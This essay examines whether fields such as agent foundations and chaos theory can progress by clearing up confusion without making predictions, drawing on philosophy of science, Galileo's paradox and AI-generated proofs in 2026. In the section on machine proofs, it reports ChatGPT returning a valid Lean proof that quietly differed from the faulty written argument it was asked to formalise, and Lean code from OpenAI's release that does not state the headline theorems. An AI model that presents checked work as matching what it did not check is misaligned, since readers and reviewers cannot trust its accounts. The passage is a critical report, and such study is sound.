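# Can a field make progress by reducing confusion rather than by making predictions?

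## What is being asked, and about which fields

Scientists usually defend a theory by pointing to what it predicts. Researchers in some fields instead say that their work removes confusion, so that people can reason about a subject on which they used to contradict themselves. Some people defend parts of chaos theory, the mathematics of systems in which tiny differences grow into large ones, in this way. Others make the same case for agent foundations, a small and mainly mathematical field motivated by the safety of future artificial intelligence. It studies what agents (systems that choose actions in pursuit of goals) are and how they reason and choose. This kind of defence is hard to assess because critics have little to refute when a field makes few predictions.

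Elizabeth Van Nostrand and Alex Altair discussed the problem in a written dialogue, *Empirical vs. Mathematical Joints of Nature*, which Van Nostrand posted to the Effective Altruism Forum on 2 July 2024. Van Nostrand is a blogger and podcaster who studies how scientific fields take shape, and Altair is a researcher in agent foundations. They were thinking of a study of how chaos theory acquired its shared concepts and methods, and Altair had been asking how agent foundations might acquire its own.

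Altair said that a scientist can ask whether a theory predicted reality correctly, but branches of mathematics do not exactly try to predict anything, so whether someone has solved a problem "feels more subjective". He grouped chaos theory and agent foundations with mathematics, as fields where people "will just generally agree whether or not their confusion was resolved". Van Nostrand asked, "Does reducing confusion without predicting phenomena do anything useful?" Altair was sure that it often does, mostly because better ideas speed up research, but he conceded that people "can notoriously feel deconfused even when their beliefs make no sense".

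She also asked whether agent foundations was reducing anyone's confusion yet. "Oh, no," he replied. He had only been predicting that if the field ever gets a common framework, it will be because somebody publishes one and readers see that it is right, as he thinks they did with Alan Turing's model of computation and Claude Shannon's measure of information.

Van Nostrand's rival idea was that a paradigm is a single solution to problems that people had believed to be unrelated. Newton's physics, for example, covered both the falling apple and the orbit of the moon. Her main example was plate tectonics. *Quick look* (2024), the pair's later survey of the applications of chaos theory, mentions that she had studied it in 2022. Geologists had known of mountain ranges, magnetic stripes in the rock of the ocean floor, and the Wallace line, a boundary in the Indonesian islands between animals of Asian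 and Australian type. Moving plates account for all three. Colliding plates push up mountains, new crust records the direction of the Earth's magnetic field as it forms and spreads, and drifting land carries its animals along.

This criterion is easier to check than agreement, since information about one of the problems either helps with the others or does not. But it still partly involves prediction. Van Nostrand credited plate tectonics with letting geologists use facts about one phenomenon to make predictions about another, which came true. She hoped that chaos theory would do the same for weather systems, eye movements and a dripping tap, and in the podcast episode *Chaos Theory in Ecology* she said she was drawn to the subject by the prospect of carrying techniques from one field into a seemingly unrelated one. In the dialogue she also acknowledged that chaos might not be a real division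 of nature. By the end she expected chaos theory to resemble Altair's examples more than plate tectonics.

She was moved by the contrast between asking "how fast does an apple fall?" and asking what an effective method is. Anyone can check an answer to the first question against the world. An effective method is, informally, a calculation that a person can carry out step by step by following fixed rules. Altair held that its definition is useful to humans "even though it doesn't exist in the territory", that is, in the world as opposed to our descriptions of it. A reader who commented on Alex and Elizabeth's post doubted this, arguing that a person writing out a calculation is a physical event and that a Turing machine is a model of that event, much as other theories are models of things we see. The objection is fair. The two questions still differ, since no instrument measures whether a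 procedure is "effective", but the objection means that a definition can fail to fit something in the world, and so can be wrong in more than a matter of taste.

### Deconfusion

The word "deconfused" in Altair's answer comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. In *2018 update: our new research directions*, Nate Soares (2018) explained deconfusion as making people able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense".

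Soares's first example is infinity. At the age of ten he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if one subtracted infinity from both sides, which seems to prove that 8 equals 0. Georg Cantor and the mathematicians after him dealt with such puzzles by defining two infinite collections as the same size when their members can be paired off with none left over. Pairing 1 with 9, 2 with 10, 3 with 11 and so on matches the whole numbers from 1 upward with those from 9 upward, so eight members more or fewer make no difference to the size. But taking one infinite collection out of another may leave nothing, eight things or infinitely many, so "infinity minus infinity" has no single answer and the proof that 8 equals 0 fails at that step. Nobody had to observe anything to find this out. Soares also stresses that others can learn the result, since at twenty he could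 think coherently about infinity without being as good a mathematician as Cantor.

His second example comes from physics. Michael Faraday discovered many electromagnetic effects by following intuitions that he could convey only in hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams, and James Clerk Maxwell later put them into a few equations. This supports what Soares says about passing ideas on, but it hardly shows that a field can progress without making predictions. Maxwell's equations predicted that electromagnetic waves exist and travel at the speed of light, and Heinrich Hertz produced such waves in the laboratory in the 1880s.

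Soares acknowledged that machine learning researchers did not use MIRI's theories, but said the theories were not intended for that. For the time being, he said, people had to judge whether MIRI's work had reduced confusion mostly from abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations of what the new understanding made possible.

Adam Shimi, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend), proposed a wider version in 2021. He uses "deconfuse" to mean dissolving a confusion by reducing the troublesome idea to ideas that people understand better, with an application in mind. The result may be a definition, a new vocabulary, or a translation into the terms of a less confused field. He does not count curing ignorance that a good textbook could fix. He also does not limit the work to fundamental theory, and credits a cooking teacher with deconfusing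 what different techniques do to food.

The application is meant to make deconfusion testable, since a definition has to serve the purpose someone wanted it for, whether or not it captures the essence of the idea. Shimi concluded that deconfusion is easier to falsify than most formal fundamental research. But he also let anything count as an application, including curiosity. A definition meant to help build a safer machine can fail this test, but when the purpose is to satisfy the researcher's curiosity, the only test is whether the researcher feels satisfied, and Altair had already warned about that feeling.

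### Neither science nor mathematics

Chaos theory studies systems that follow fixed, often simple rules but behave irregularly. Its best-known idea is sensitive dependence, the growth of tiny differences in the starting state until they dominate the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) explains that this growth bears on how far anyone can predict the system's future. An older version of the entry traces the intensive study of such growth to a 1963 paper in which Edward Lorenz noted it in a weather model.

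Agent foundations studies how real agents differ from the usual model, in which a decision-maker stands outside its environment and acts on it as a chess player acts on a board. A real agent is part of the world and smaller than it, has to reason about itself, and may contain parts that work against each other. MIRI, which published its first agenda for the field in 2014, calls this situation embedded agency and looks for mathematics that describes it.

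*Agent foundations: not really math, not really science* (Altair, 2025) contrasts agent foundations with the textbook pictures of science and mathematics. In the picture of science, somebody observes a phenomenon and looks for a simple theory whose outputs match the observations. The theory is validated if it correctly predicts observations that nobody had yet made. In the picture of mathematics, one derives theorems from axioms and rules of inference. The theorems need not describe anything real, and mathematicians decide which ones matter partly on aesthetic grounds.

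Each picture has its own way of catching mistakes. In physics, measurements eventually contradict a false theory, and in mathematics, other mathematicians can find the gap in a false theorem's proof. Agent foundations studies things in the world, as physics does, but its method is mathematical proof. Suppose a researcher defines an agent as a system that always picks the action with the best expected result by its own fixed scale of values, and then proves that every such system has some property. A referee can check the proof, but the proof cannot show that people, companies or future AI systems fit the definition, and the theorem's usefulness depends on whether they do. Altair acknowledges the difficulty in his own terms, saying that he and his colleagues are not yet sure which mathematical objects are the right ones to work with, but he sees no role for experiments in his work.

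A reply to him, *Agent foundations paradigmatizing in math and science*, tries to bring the field closer to science. It suggests that searching for good axioms and definitions is itself a kind of experimenting, done in thought, where experiments are quick, need few resources and can deal with abstract structures. This describes the field's daily work well enough, but it does not supply the missing check, because the person who runs a thought experiment also decides how it comes out.

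The same puzzle arises for only part of chaos theory. Van Nostrand allowed that the theory may have a purely mathematical version, alongside the one that is supposed to yield insights across many domains. In the second version, people apply the equations to weather or animal populations, where observations can contradict the results.

### Paradigms, and fields that have none

Van Nostrand and Altair take the term "paradigm" from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn and his book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. A paradigm is, roughly, a shared set of concepts, methods and model solutions within which a field works. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, it drives research in settled periods by supplying puzzles for scientists to solve. Kuhn used the term in more than one way. A Routledge reading guide distinguishes three senses, the broadest of which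 includes the whole network of theory, values and goals that guides a scientist's daily work.

According to Kuhn, before a field has a paradigm, competing schools disagree about procedures, theories and even metaphysics. Such a field is usually called "pre-paradigmatic", and people in agent foundations describe their own field this way. Dovetail, Altair's research group, explains the term as meaning that the field lacks a generally agreed set of concepts, theories and methods, but that researchers do agree on a cluster of phenomena and problems for which they want a paradigm. Dovetail says this is why so many of its research problems take the form of deconfusion or finding definitions.

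The "pre-" in the label suggests that a paradigm is on its way, which is in doubt. Kuhn was also writing about the natural sciences, according to the Routledge guide, so applying his pattern to a field that works by proof extends it beyond his subject. Even when a paradigm arrives, it does not settle every dispute about its worth. Kuhn (1962) observed that when groups with different paradigms argue, each uses its own paradigm to defend that paradigm. He did not think this circularity made their arguments wrong, but it does mean that an outsider cannot simply take insiders' word.

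### Three questions that people run together

Whether a field is a science, whether it makes progress and whether it deserves support are separate questions, but discussions easily mix them. In a long comment on Altair's 2025 essay, an anonymous writer raises all three. The writer objects that agent foundations runs no experiments, says that approaches without such feedback almost universally fail, and suggests that the field might be only a cute branch of mathematics, asking "why should anyone give you any money or status".

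Whether a field is a science depends on how strictly one defines science. In *The Knowledge Machine*, Strevens proposes a strict "iron rule" that keeps philosophical, theological and aesthetic reasoning out of official scientific argument and allows only empirical testing. Most of what agent foundations produces would fall outside science by this rule, as would number theory, which has nonetheless made progress since Euclid.

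Progress is harder to define, even for fields that are clearly sciences. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, Kuhn accepted that science progresses but denied that it progresses toward anything. If people can dispute what progress means in physics, those who defend a field without predictions should explain more fully what they mean by it.

Whether to support a field depends on more than its progress, especially on how much time is available and what else the same people could do. Altair, in *My research agenda in agent foundations*, thinks that an additional person would do more good by slowing down AI development than by joining his field, although he judges that his own talent for theory makes the field the better choice for him. A reader of the *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* similarly welcomed the institute's turn toward policy and outreach, believing that technical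 work on alignment was very unlikely to succeed fast enough. Both opinions are compatible with believing that the theory is improving.

Anyone judging such a field first needs a standard of progress that the field could fail to meet. The next question is whether the field really makes no predictions. Chaos theory is a good test case because Altair himself suggested that people can use the concept of chaos to tell which systems they can expect to predict at all. Where predictions are scarce, the field has to be judged mainly by its definitions. One can ask whether an exact definition captures the idea people had in mind, as with computability, and then what it lets them do that they could not do before. Information theory and catastrophe theory (a mathematical theory of sudden jumps) had very different results on this second test. The feeling of clarity and the agreement of practitioners come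 after these tests, because a poor concept can produce either. Agent foundations then has to meet the same tests, starting with what it has clarified so far and moving on to whether researchers can try its ideas on existing AI systems.

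## Decide what is to count as progress

Almost any field can claim to have made progress in some sense, so anyone judging it should decide which sense to use before looking at its record. In *Scientific Progress Without Justification*, Dellsén treats the question as one about what kind of change in scientists' theories of a phenomenon is an improvement, where "theory" also covers models, hypotheses and laws. He adds that any answer is partly a recommendation. For instance, if progress is the growth of knowledge, then scientists ought to choose research that adds to knowledge. A critic can attack that answer by showing that following it would lead scientists to choose badly.

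### Four accounts of scientific progress

Ilkka Niiniluoto, a Finnish philosopher who developed an idea of Karl Popper's, holds that science progresses when the theories scientists accept come closer to the truth. This view rightly allows a false theory to count as progress, since Newton's mechanics is wrong in detail but was still a great advance on Aristotle's. It is hard, though, to define "closer" when both theories are false. In 1974, David Miller and Pavel Tichý showed that Popper's definition never ranks one false theory closer to the truth than another. Niiniluoto instead measures how far the situations a theory allows are from the actual one.

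The philosopher Alexander Bird objects that a theory can be true by luck. In 1903 the physicist René Blondlot claimed to have observed N-rays, a form of radiation that does not exist. Bird imagines that N-rays had existed but Blondlot's observations were just as worthless. Physics would then have moved closer to the truth, yet Bird thinks it would be wrong to call this progress. Dellsén retells the case but distrusts the method, because it rests on what people are inclined to say about an imaginary episode.

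Miller raised another difficulty, which is that a ranking by closeness to the truth can depend on the choice of words. Suppose that today is hot, rainy and windy. One forecaster said cold, rainy and windy, and another said cold, dry and still. The first made one mistake and the second made three, so the first seems closer to the truth. Now suppose we call a day "Minnesotan" if it is either hot and rainy or cold and dry, and "Arizonan" if it is either hot and windy or cold and still. In this vocabulary the truth is hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan. The second forecast becomes cold, Minnesotan and Arizonan, with one mistake, while the first becomes cold, not Minnesotan and not Arizonan, with three. The ranking has flipped, although the forecasts are the same. "Rainy" is no doubt a better word than "Minnesotan", but then the measure works only after somebody has chosen good concepts, so a field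 whose job is to find good concepts cannot use it to show progress.

In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), Larry Laudan proposed a measure of scientific progress that does not depend on truth. It adds up the empirical problems a theory solves, weighted by their importance, and subtracts the theory's anomalies and the conceptual problems it creates. Anomalies are observations that the theory cannot account for but a rival can. A theory has a conceptual problem if it contradicts itself, relies on a vague term, or conflicts with something else that scientists accept. Newton's theory of gravity, for example, had bodies acting on each other across empty space, which many of his contemporaries thought impossible. By Laudan's measure, a theory can improve without any new observations if one of its contradictions is removed. Laudan agreed with the nineteenth-century philosopher William Whewell that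 clarifying meanings is one of the main ways science advances.

Laudan's account suits agent foundations best, but it is also the easiest to satisfy. Dellsén points out that neither the problems nor their solutions have to be grounded in reality. Bird gives the example of the medieval scholar Nicole Oresme, who believed, like his contemporaries, that hot goat's blood splits diamonds. Someone who explained how the blood does this would have solved a problem by the standards of the day, and Laudan would have to call that progress. A group of theorists could likewise make progress, on this account, by inventing confusions and then clearing them up. Problems are also hard to count, since a researcher can write up one contradiction as one problem or five.

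Bird proposed in 2007 that science progresses by accumulating knowledge. Knowledge must be true, which rules out the goat's blood, and justified, which rules out the lucky N-rays. Dellsén objects to the justification requirement. If a discipline has accepted one radically false theory after another about some phenomenon, its record gives everyone a reason to doubt the next one, however good the direct evidence looks. The next theory would then not be knowledge, and accepting it would not be progress. Researchers who wanted to make progress would have to avoid the subjects on which earlier theories had failed, which Dellsén thinks are the ones that most need work.

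His second argument concerns theories that unify. Suppose physicists have ten laws, each 95 per cent probable and independent of the others. The probability that all ten are true is only about 60 per cent, and a single theory that implies all ten cannot be more probable than that. The physicists might therefore know each law without knowing the theory that unites them. If progress required knowledge, unification of the kind that Van Nostrand admired in plate tectonics could fail to be progress because it covers so much. Bird's defenders could reply that the new theory at least implies some proposition that becomes known. But then, Dellsén says, any number of falsehoods would count as progress as long as one known truth came with them.

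Dellsén holds that science progresses when it increases understanding of natural phenomena. He defines understanding something, roughly, as grasping how to explain or predict some aspect of it correctly. Several philosophers have objected that understanding something requires justified beliefs about it, and perhaps knowledge of it. If they are right, his account turns into Bird's, but Dellsén thinks they are mistaken. His definition is useful here because it requires correct explanations or predictions, which other people can check, so a researcher's sense of having understood is not enough.

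In 2019, Yafeng Shan proposed another account, which he calls functional, though other writers use that label for Laudan's. Shan looks at practices, while the others look at theories. He argues that science progresses when researchers propose more useful model practices, meaning ways of defining and solving problems that others can repeat and that lead to new testable problems in other areas. On this account, posing a problem well counts toward progress even before anyone has solved it, but a clever definition that nobody else takes up does not.

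### Constituting progress and promoting it

Dellsén, following Bird, distinguishes changes that constitute progress from those that only promote it. J. J. Thomson pictured the atom as a ball of positive charge with electrons dotted through it, and Ernest Rutherford replaced the ball with a small nucleus. That change constituted progress because it was an improvement whatever came of it later. Gathering the evidence was progress only in the sense that it helped bring about such changes.

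Dellsén counts developing new formalisms, like gathering evidence, as promoting progress rather than constituting it. *Would Disagreement Undermine Progress?*, by Dellsén, Lawler and Norton, argues that a discipline can progress while its experts disagree. It holds that new questions, research tools and frameworks matter only insofar as they help people answer some question. Much of what a field like agent foundations produces is of this sort. For example, a definition of "agent" doesn't answer any question about a particular agent, but it may help somebody answer one.

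People who defend such fields tend to claim both that reducing confusion promotes progress and that it is itself progress. Altair made the first claim when he told Van Nostrand that reducing confusion is useful because better ideas speed up research. Soares claimed that people can now think about infinity without talking nonsense, and if that is an improvement, it is one already, whether or not anybody uses it. The two claims need different evidence. Anyone can judge the second now by looking at what people used to get wrong. The first is a forecast about later research, and people in a field can keep making it for decades because the results that would confirm it may always be still to come.

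Bird's distinction is between two reasons for valuing a piece of work, and both can apply to the same piece. Rutherford's model of the atom was better than Thomson's, and it also gave Niels Bohr something to build on. A critic can use the distinction to ask which reason a defender is giving.

### Galileo's paradox

The accounts disagree most clearly about a case in which nobody discovered any new fact about nature. In *Two New Sciences* (1638), Galileo has one of his characters compare the whole numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on with the squares 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. There seem to be fewer squares, because the whole numbers include all of them and many others. The squares also become rarer as the numbers get larger, making up a tenth of the numbers up to 100, a hundredth of those up to 10,000 and a thousandth of those up to a million. But every whole number has exactly one square, and every square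 has exactly one root, so the two can be paired, 1 with 1, 2 with 4, 3 with 9 and so on, with none left over on either side. There therefore seem to be as many squares as whole numbers.

Two principles produce the contradiction. One is that a whole is greater than its part, which Euclid listed among his common notions. The other is that two collections have equally many members if their members can be paired one to one. The two principles never conflict for finite collections, so nobody had needed to ask which one defined "fewer". Galileo's character concludes that "equal", "greater" and "less" do not apply to infinite quantities.

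In the 1870s Georg Cantor accepted both that the squares are a proper part of the whole numbers and that they can be paired one to one with the whole numbers, and he gave each relation its own name. The two facts seem contradictory only if we use "fewer" for both relations. The definition of size that Soares praised uses only the pairing. Cantor's friend Richard Dedekind turned the paradox into a definition, calling a collection infinite if it can be paired one to one with a proper part of itself.

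Laudan would count this as progress because it removed a contradiction between two accepted principles. But Galileo's ban on comparing infinite quantities had also removed it, and required less new theory. Laudan would also have to subtract the conceptual problems that came with Cantor's approach. The most famous is Bertrand Russell's collection of all collections that do not contain themselves, which contains itself if and only if it does not. Cantor's approach is still better on balance, mainly because of what he could prove. In 1874 he showed that the points on a line cannot be paired with the whole numbers. So there is more than one infinite size, which nobody could have discovered under Galileo's ban.

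Bird can find some new knowledge here, but less than one might expect. Galileo already knew that the squares are only some of the numbers and that they pair off. People learned from Cantor that these two facts are compatible and that the argument that they conflict relies on an ambiguity. Niiniluoto's account has more difficulty. A definition is neither true nor false, so adopting one brings nobody closer to the truth. The pairing holds in every possible situation, so it does not help to identify the actual one. Dellsén's account fits the case well in spirit, because a student who has grasped Cantor's distinction can explain where the paradox goes wrong and work out what to say about the even numbers or the primes. But Dellsén wrote about natural phenomena, so somebody has to extend his account to mathematics before it applies. Shan would point to the practice of comparing collections by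 pairing, which mathematicians later applied to fractions, curves and functions.

So a pure clarification can be progress on most of these accounts. It is much less clear that Cantor's answer is the only right one. In *Numerosities of labelled sets* (2003), Vieri Benci and Mauro Di Nasso worked out a theory that keeps Euclid's principle and gives up pairing as the test of equal size. They label each member of a collection with a whole number, using each label only finitely many times, and count the members with labels up to n. If every whole number is its own label, the count for all the whole numbers is n, and the count for the squares is the square root of n, rounded down. From n = 2 onward the count for the squares is always smaller, and the theory assigns them a smaller infinite number, called their numerosity. A part always has a smaller numerosity than the whole. Adding eight members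 to an infinite collection increases its numerosity by eight, so Soares's puzzle about 8 plus infinity does not arise.

A drawback of the theory is that it must settle some comparisons arbitrarily, such as whether there are as many even numbers as odd ones. Up to any even n there are equally many of each, and up to any odd n there is one more odd number. Their numerosities must therefore be equal or differ by one, but nothing about the two collections determines which. The theory settles all such cases at once with a mathematical device called an ultrafilter, but Benci and Di Nasso need a kind of ultrafilter whose existence mathematicians cannot prove from the standard axioms. Matthew Parker argued in 2013 that any theory of this type must either cover very little or contain a great deal that is arbitrary and misleading.

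Paolo Mancosu asked in 2009 whether Cantor's theory of infinite number was inevitable. The logician Kurt Gödel had thought so. He argued that the number of things in a collection cannot depend on what the things are like or how they are arranged, so if each whole number could be turned into its square, the count would stay the same. Mancosu answered that numerosity gives a coherent way to reject this step, and that mathematicians over the centuries had often shared the intuition behind numerosity. This means that nobody is forced to accept Gödel's principle, even though it is attractive.

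This weakens Altair's case for expecting readers to recognise the right framework for agent foundations when it appears. Cantor's readers eventually saw that the paradox was gone, but reading Benci and Di Nasso would also have removed it. Readers can see that a confusion has disappeared without knowing whether the new concept is the best one or the only one that would have worked. Mathematicians mostly use Cantor's notion because it needs no labels, applies to every set and leads to theorems. Rudolf Carnap, who studied how exact concepts replace vague ones, asked that a new concept be useful in this way as well as fit the old idea.

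### Rigour or understanding

Mathematics progresses without predictive tests, but mathematicians disagree about what that progress consists in. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn set off the best-known argument in 1993, in the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society*. Many ideas from theoretical physics were entering geometry at the time, often without proofs. Jaffe and Quinn accepted that speculation is valuable, but said that it needs proof to establish what is true, just as theoretical physics needs experiments. They wanted authors to label speculative work as speculative, and a large share of the credit to go to whoever eventually proves the result. Otherwise, they warned, a famous mathematician can claim a theorem without proving it, and younger mathematicians can neither rely on it nor get credit for completing the proof. One of their examples was William Thurston, who had announced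 a major theorem about three-dimensional spaces and never published the whole proof.

Thurston replied in 1994 with *On proof and progress in mathematics*. He thought the right question was how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics, not the usual one of how they prove theorems. His own career had taught him the difference. As a young man he proved many results about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, and wrote them up in the ordinary style. Within a few years most people had left the subject, because they believed he was finishing it off and because his papers gave them theorems but little of the thinking behind them. With three-dimensional spaces he therefore put his effort into lectures, notes and examples, so that others could learn to think as he did, and a community grew up around that work.

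One can read the two papers as disagreeing about what counts as progress. For Thurston, progress is understanding, and proofs promote it. Jaffe and Quinn cared about understanding too, but they thought nobody could safely build on it until a proof had shown which intuitions were true. History offers support for both views. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. Mathematicians found it clear and convincing for eleven years, until Percy Heawood spotted the mistake.

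Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken needed a computer to prove the four-colour theorem in 1976. They supposed that some map requires five colours and considered the smallest such map. They then listed nearly two thousand arrangements of neighbouring countries and showed that this smallest map would have to contain at least one of them. For each arrangement, the computer verified that a four-colouring of a certain smaller map could be extended to any map containing the arrangement, so no map containing it could be the smallest exception. It follows that no map requires five colours. The calculations took about 1,200 hours, and no person could read through them.

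Many mathematicians disliked the result. Thurston thought that they hardly doubted the theorem but wanted to understand why it is true, which a list of cases did not help them do. Bird's and Dellsén's accounts differ on whether the result was progress, because people in 1976 came to know that four colours are enough but understood the fact little better than before.

A later case shows that doubt could be real too. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which states that no way of stacking equal spheres is denser than the way greengrocers stack oranges. After four years of work, twelve referees said they were 99 per cent sure the proof was correct, as Xataka recounts in *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*. Hales was not satisfied, so in 2003 he began a project to have a computer check every logical step. He completed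 it in 2014.

### Proofs that nobody yet understands

Until recently, such cases were rare enough that mathematicians treated them as oddities. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* (Free Press Journal) describes 372 families of related results from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed to have solved 63 per cent of the 372 problems completely and special cases of another 27 per cent.

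OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day later because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, as Techno-Science reports in *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the rest to be correct or repairable. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI rubbish and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Michael Douglas of Harvard thought the release began a new era. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports all three opinions. They are compatible, because a theorem can be true and important even if its proof is unreadable.

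About 42 per cent of the main results came with code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, recommends testing such code before trusting it. The tests are whether the code states the right theorem, whether it runs, whether it proves exactly that statement and whether it exploits a fault in Lean. Nobody had yet run them systematically on OpenAI's release. According to a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes from the post, around 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code have code that does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an open question in algebra since 1960, but the headline theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper, and OpenAI had never claimed otherwise.

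Even when the code proves the right theorem, it may not support the written argument. For example, in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for the same argument in Lean. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factors, so Lean accepted it even though the written proof was wrong.

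They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. In September OpenAI had announced a proof that solutions can break down in a finite time. At one point the written paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the Lean code uses five and reaches the weaker bound by a different route. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. The mismatch hardly matters for knowing whether the theorem holds, but it matters a good deal to readers who want to know why, because the proof they are reading is not the one that was checked.

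The sharpest case is the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and concerns the points at which a certain function equals zero and, through them, how prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had run the code, two independent tools had compared the theorem with the standard statement, and several separate programs had checked the proof.

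Alpöge published no version for human readers, Hindustan Times reports in *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. He admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his account of them "might make zero sense". According to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Fields medalist James Maynard was delighted that someone had solved the problem but found how it was done "slightly unsatisfying". He noted that no human yet fully understands the proof.

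On Bird's account, 21 November 2026 was one of the great days of mathematics, because a proposition that people had wondered about for 167 years became known, with about as strong a justification as mathematicians ever have. Laudan could count a very large problem as solved. On Thurston's view, the day promoted progress, but the progress itself will come when people learn the ideas. The Lean and Mathlib communities ended their announcement by looking forward to work that will explain those ideas.

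Working mathematicians are divided in much the same way. Dongryul Kim, a number theorist in London, found in October that a proof by OpenAI simplified his research. According to Vedomosti's *FT* (2026), he told the Financial Times that he was glad to have the problem solved but did not know whether anyone understood the proof yet. Marcus du Sautoy was simply pleased. AI had helped him settle a conjecture he had worked on for forty years, and he thought he would otherwise have died without knowing the answer. According to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), Kim's supervisor, Ana Caraiani, said that the role of mathematics was never just to prove results, and described it as building structures and understanding them.

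In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) gives a practical reason for wanting to understand new mathematical ideas. He knows of no direct application of OpenAI's October results, but he is sure that the relevant mathematicians would find all sorts of uses for the new ideas if they grasped them. He also sees that someone could avoid this conclusion by leaving the understanding to AI models too, an option Thurston never had to consider. If a machine can apply an idea that no person grasps, further results no longer require human understanding, and anyone who still wants it has to value it for its own sake.

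### What a proof leaves open

The Riemann proof had the advantage that experts had agreed on the statement before the proof existed. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had already reported a formal version, and Alpöge's code had to match a text he had not written. This matters because, as the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* explains, anyone can define some other complicated statement, name it after the Riemann hypothesis and prove it. Lean cannot detect this, so an expert has to read the definition and confirm that it means what mathematicians mean.

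An expert can do this for the Riemann hypothesis because mathematicians settled its terms long ago. A new concept may have no agreed meaning to compare with, so the expert has to judge whether the definition is a good one, which a proof cannot establish. Galileo's paradox is an example. It is a theorem that the squares and the whole numbers have the same size in Cantor's sense. Under Benci and Di Nasso's assumptions, it is also a theorem that the squares have the smaller numerosity. A computer could verify both proofs, but we would still have to decide which notion of size to use.

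Agent foundations is in this position with most of its central terms, and now that machines can produce proofs by the hundred, a long list of theorems is weaker evidence of progress there than it used to be. A better standard draws on both Laudan and Thurston. People who claim to have cleared up a confusion should be able to write it down as an argument that competent people could not answer, and to show which step the new concept blocks. Other people should then be able to learn the concept and use it correctly on cases that its inventors never discussed. Cantor's pairing meets both demands, as a schoolchild can check. A field fails if it has no such argument to show, or if its argument troubled nobody outside the field, as with the question of how goat's blood splits diamonds.

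## Check whether the field really makes no predictions: chaos theory

Parts of chaos theory gave numerical predictions about fluids, which physicists tested, and weather services now use ideas from it to estimate how far people can trust a forecast. Altair, however, grouped chaos theory with mathematics, among the fields that do not exactly try to predict anything.

### How small errors grow

One rule studied in chaos theory replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x), then does the same to each result. Starting from 0.3 gives 0.84, then 0.5376, then about 0.994, and from almost any start the numbers keep jumping around between 0 and 1 without settling down. The rule contains no randomness, so starting from exactly the same number always gives exactly the same sequence.

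Two calculations that repeatedly replace x with 4x(1 − x) soon disagree if they start from slightly different numbers. One step makes a small difference almost four times as large when x is near 0 or 1, but shrinks it when x is near one half. A change of variable shows the average effect. If x = sin²θ, then 4x(1 − x) = sin²(2θ), so each step doubles the angle θ and any error in it.

Suppose we measure the start to within one millionth and call a forecast useless once its error reaches one tenth. The error has to grow by a factor of 100,000, which takes about 17 doublings. Measuring a thousand times better buys only about ten more steps, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand. The general formula for the prediction horizon T is

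T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ),

where δ is the error at the start and Δ is the largest error we can tolerate. The number λ, called the Lyapunov exponent, is the average rate at which the logarithm of a small error grows. It equals ln 2, or about 0.69 per step, for this map. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026), which deals with AI weather forecasting, gives a version for systems in which errors grow in several directions at once. It divides the information in the starting measurement by the rate at which the system loses information. Our measurement supplies about 17 bits more than we need at the end, and each step uses up one.

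Someone who knows λ can therefore predict when forecasts will fail. For example, a programmer who moves a simulation of orbiting bodies to a new processor can test the new version by comparing short runs with those from the old one. Long runs will diverge because of rounding differences alone, even if the new version works.

A chaotic system can have an exact solution. In the same example, the angle after n steps is 2ⁿθ, but this formula doesn't help a forecaster who does not know θ exactly. People can also control some things they cannot predict. Nobody can predict a pinball's path for more than about a dozen bounces, yet good players score highly by catching the ball on the flippers and aiming it again.

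### What Lorenz added

In his 1963 paper Lorenz reduced a model of convection, the overturning of a fluid heated from below, to three equations:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

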